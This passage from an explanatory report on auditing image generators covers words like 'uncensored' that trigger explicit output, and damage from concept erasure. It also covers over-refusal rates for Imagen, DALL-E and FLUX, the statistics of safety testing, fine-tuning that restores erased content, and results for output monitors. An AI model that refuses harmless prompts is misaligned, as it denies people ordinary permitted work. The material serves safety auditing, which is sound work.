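A repair that lowers the encoder's association score for "uncensored" from 2.0 to 0.1 has failed if 6 per cent of the pictures are still sexual.

One possible reason is that a generator can still draw a concept after fairly large changes to the embedding. When Pham and colleagues added noise to a prompt's embedding, the model still drew the concept with high probability. The repair may also have missed some token embeddings that the generator receives, or the generator may have learned its own response to the word. The auditor can repeat the embedding-replacement experiments on the repaired model to see which positions still produce the effect.

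The opposite result, a high score with harmless pictures, is normal when only the generator has been repaired. The model passes, but the association would remain in the encoder, and another generator using the same encoder could respond to it.

### When harmless prompts suffer

A model can be badly damaged even if its average quality score barely changes. Moon and colleagues found that ESD raised FID only from 13.2 to 15.7, but the share of correct pictures for related words fell from 61 to 12 per cent. Some of that fall may be desirable, since words close to an unsafe concept may be unsafe too. But erasing Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, also made the model worse at drawing bananas, which are harmless. The original model drew a banana in eight of ten pictures, compared with two after ESD and one after Receler.

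Saha and colleagues measured this damage with 5,056 prompts about everyday objects. Before erasure, the model correctly drew about 92 per cent of the things it was supposed to keep. Afterwards it correctly drew 53 to 67 per cent, depending on the method. The losses were worst for things similar to the erased one. For example, after they erased "blue couch", the model couldn't draw a blue chair.

Erasing a concept can also move adjectives to the wrong object. Saha and colleagues erased one of two objects in a prompt and checked whether the other took on its adjective. With "bench" erased, a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird. By one automatic measure, such mix-ups rose from 35 per cent of pictures to between 52 and 61 per cent. The study covers only objects and simple attributes such as colour, so it can't show how often a repair to a permission word would cause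 them.

A drop in the cosine similarity between pictures and their prompts can reveal broad damage. On Zhang and colleagues' scale, the similarity fell from 30.97 to 25.08 after MACE removed unsafe content from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only to 30.48 after another method, TRCE. For "unfiltered cider", the auditor also needs specific questions, such as whether the picture shows a cloudy drink in a glass. People could compare pictures from the two models without knowing which model made each one.

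A system may also refuse a harmless prompt, which researchers call over-refusal. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems with harmless prompts that looked risky and with harmful versions of the same prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts each system refused.

| System | Sexual, harmless | Sexual, harmful | Violent, harmless | Violent, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
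| Imagen 3 | 68.0 | 100.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| DALL-E 3, API | 34.0 | 98.5 | 15.0 | 53.5 |
| DALL-E 3, ChatGPT | 36.5 | 100.0 | 34.0 | 69.0 |
| FLUX1.1-Pro, strictest setting | 62.0 | 99.5 | 86.5 | 97.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a safety filter | 7.5 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Cheng and colleagues found that, across all nine categories they studied, systems that responded more safely to harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. Refusal rates were much higher than for everyday prompts because the study kept mainly prompts that another model often refused. But "unfiltered cider" poses the same problem, since it combines a suspicious word with a harmless meaning.

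For sexual content, rewriting the harmless prompts reduced FLUX1.1-Pro's refusals from 62.0 to 41.9 per cent, but only 66.2 per cent of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

These systems date from 2023 and 2024, but anecdotal evidence suggests that the problem continues. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains that the API for a newer model, gpt-image-2, rejected requests that ChatGPT accepted. The quoted error message gives the category, "sexual", and shows that the check on the finished picture caused the rejection. An auditor should save such messages because they show which check to adjust.

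### How much a clean result proves

If the true rate of explicit pictures is $p$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this probability is 5 per cent. Solving for the number of trials gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

If 300 trials produce no explicit picture, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, or nearly 10,000 pictures in a million. To show that the rate is below 0.01 per cent, the auditor needs 29,956 trials without an explicit picture. If one appears, the auditor needs about 47,400 trials in total.

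In practice the test has to be larger still. If the detector catches only 90 per cent of explicit pictures, the test needs about 33,300 pictures. If it also wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless pictures, people will have to check about 170 false alarms. Using 20 seeds per prompt, with the correlation of 0.2 from the earlier example, would multiply the number of pictures needed by about 4.8. If the limit applies to each permission word separately, each word needs its own trials.

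The limit should depend on how many people will use the model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion pictures a week with its systems. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a permission word (an invented figure) and 0.01 per cent of those prompts produced explicit pictures, there would be 400 such pictures a week. At 1 per cent, there would be 40,000.

A limit of 0.01 per cent may also be impossible to meet for reasons unrelated to the word. In the earlier worked example, about 0.3 per cent of pictures were sexual even without "uncensored". Repairing the word's link can't lower that figure, so the auditor should judge the repair by how much the word still raises the rate, and apply the absolute limit to the whole system.

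### Models that other people can change

An acceptance test applies to one version of a model. A company that runs the model on its own servers controls that version and any filters around it, but with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, users can change both.

Fine-tuning can also restore what the developer removed, because it changes the model to fit new pictures and ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve an earlier repair. Kamachee and colleagues counted explicit fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 2, which shows that this is a practical problem even for a model with filtered training data. More generally, researchers have often recovered content that concept erasure seemed to have removed.

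An auditor can partly test how durable a repair is by fine-tuning several copies of the repaired model on harmless image collections, such as pets or landscapes, and repeating the paired-prompt test. If "uncensored" regains its effect, the repair is fragile. If it doesn't, other training data could still bring the link back, so a certificate for an open model should apply only to the exact version it names.

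### Removing the association or relying on checks

Developers could aim to remove the association itself, or they could accept it and check prompts and pictures instead. OpenAI's published tests are closer to the second approach. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes language-model checks on each request, followed by a separate monitor that examines the inputs and the finished picture. OpenAI tested the complete system on prompts that it had written to produce forbidden pictures. The results for the main model, in per cent, were:

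| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Violence or gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 |

For sexual prompts, the system's safety depended mostly on blocking. The reported percentages are consistent with the checks missing one unsafe picture in a set of 193 sexual prompts. If so, the true rate of missed unsafe pictures could be as high as 2.4 per cent. The previous version's rate was 2.07 per cent, or four pictures, but the difference isn't statistically significant. For extremism, the card reports a rate of 0.00 per cent, but its figures are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts, so the true rate could be as high as 7.4 per cent.

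The card gives no refusal rate for harmless prompts and no results for permission words. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes the same kind of test and likewise warns that its figures don't represent ordinary use.

Developers have good reasons to rely on checks. A check on the finished picture works whichever word caused the problem, including words that nobody thought to test. A developer can update it without retraining the generator and without spoiling pictures of bananas or blue chairs. The link with explicit pictures may also be part of what "uncensored" means, so a model that has lost it may understand English less well. For a service that only its developer runs, the pictures users see matter most, and OpenAI's results suggest that checks can stop nearly all sexual pictures even when people ask for them.

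One reason to remove the link is to help users who never wanted an explicit picture. If someone asks for an "unfiltered portrait" and the generator draws nudity, a successful check only blocks the picture, while a successful repair gives them the portrait they asked for. Results from Cheng and colleagues suggest that stricter checks would also refuse more harmless requests. Checks also don't protect people who run an open model without them, which is one reason Pham and colleagues prefer to change the model itself.

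Whether to accept the association or remove it depends on who will run the model and how precise the repair is. For a hosted service, the auditor can accept the association if the complete system rarely shows unrequested explicit pictures and rarely refuses the harmless phrases. Developers should publish both rates, because a system that refused every prompt would show no explicit pictures. An open-weight model should pass the paired-prompt test with its filters switched off, because some users will run it that way.
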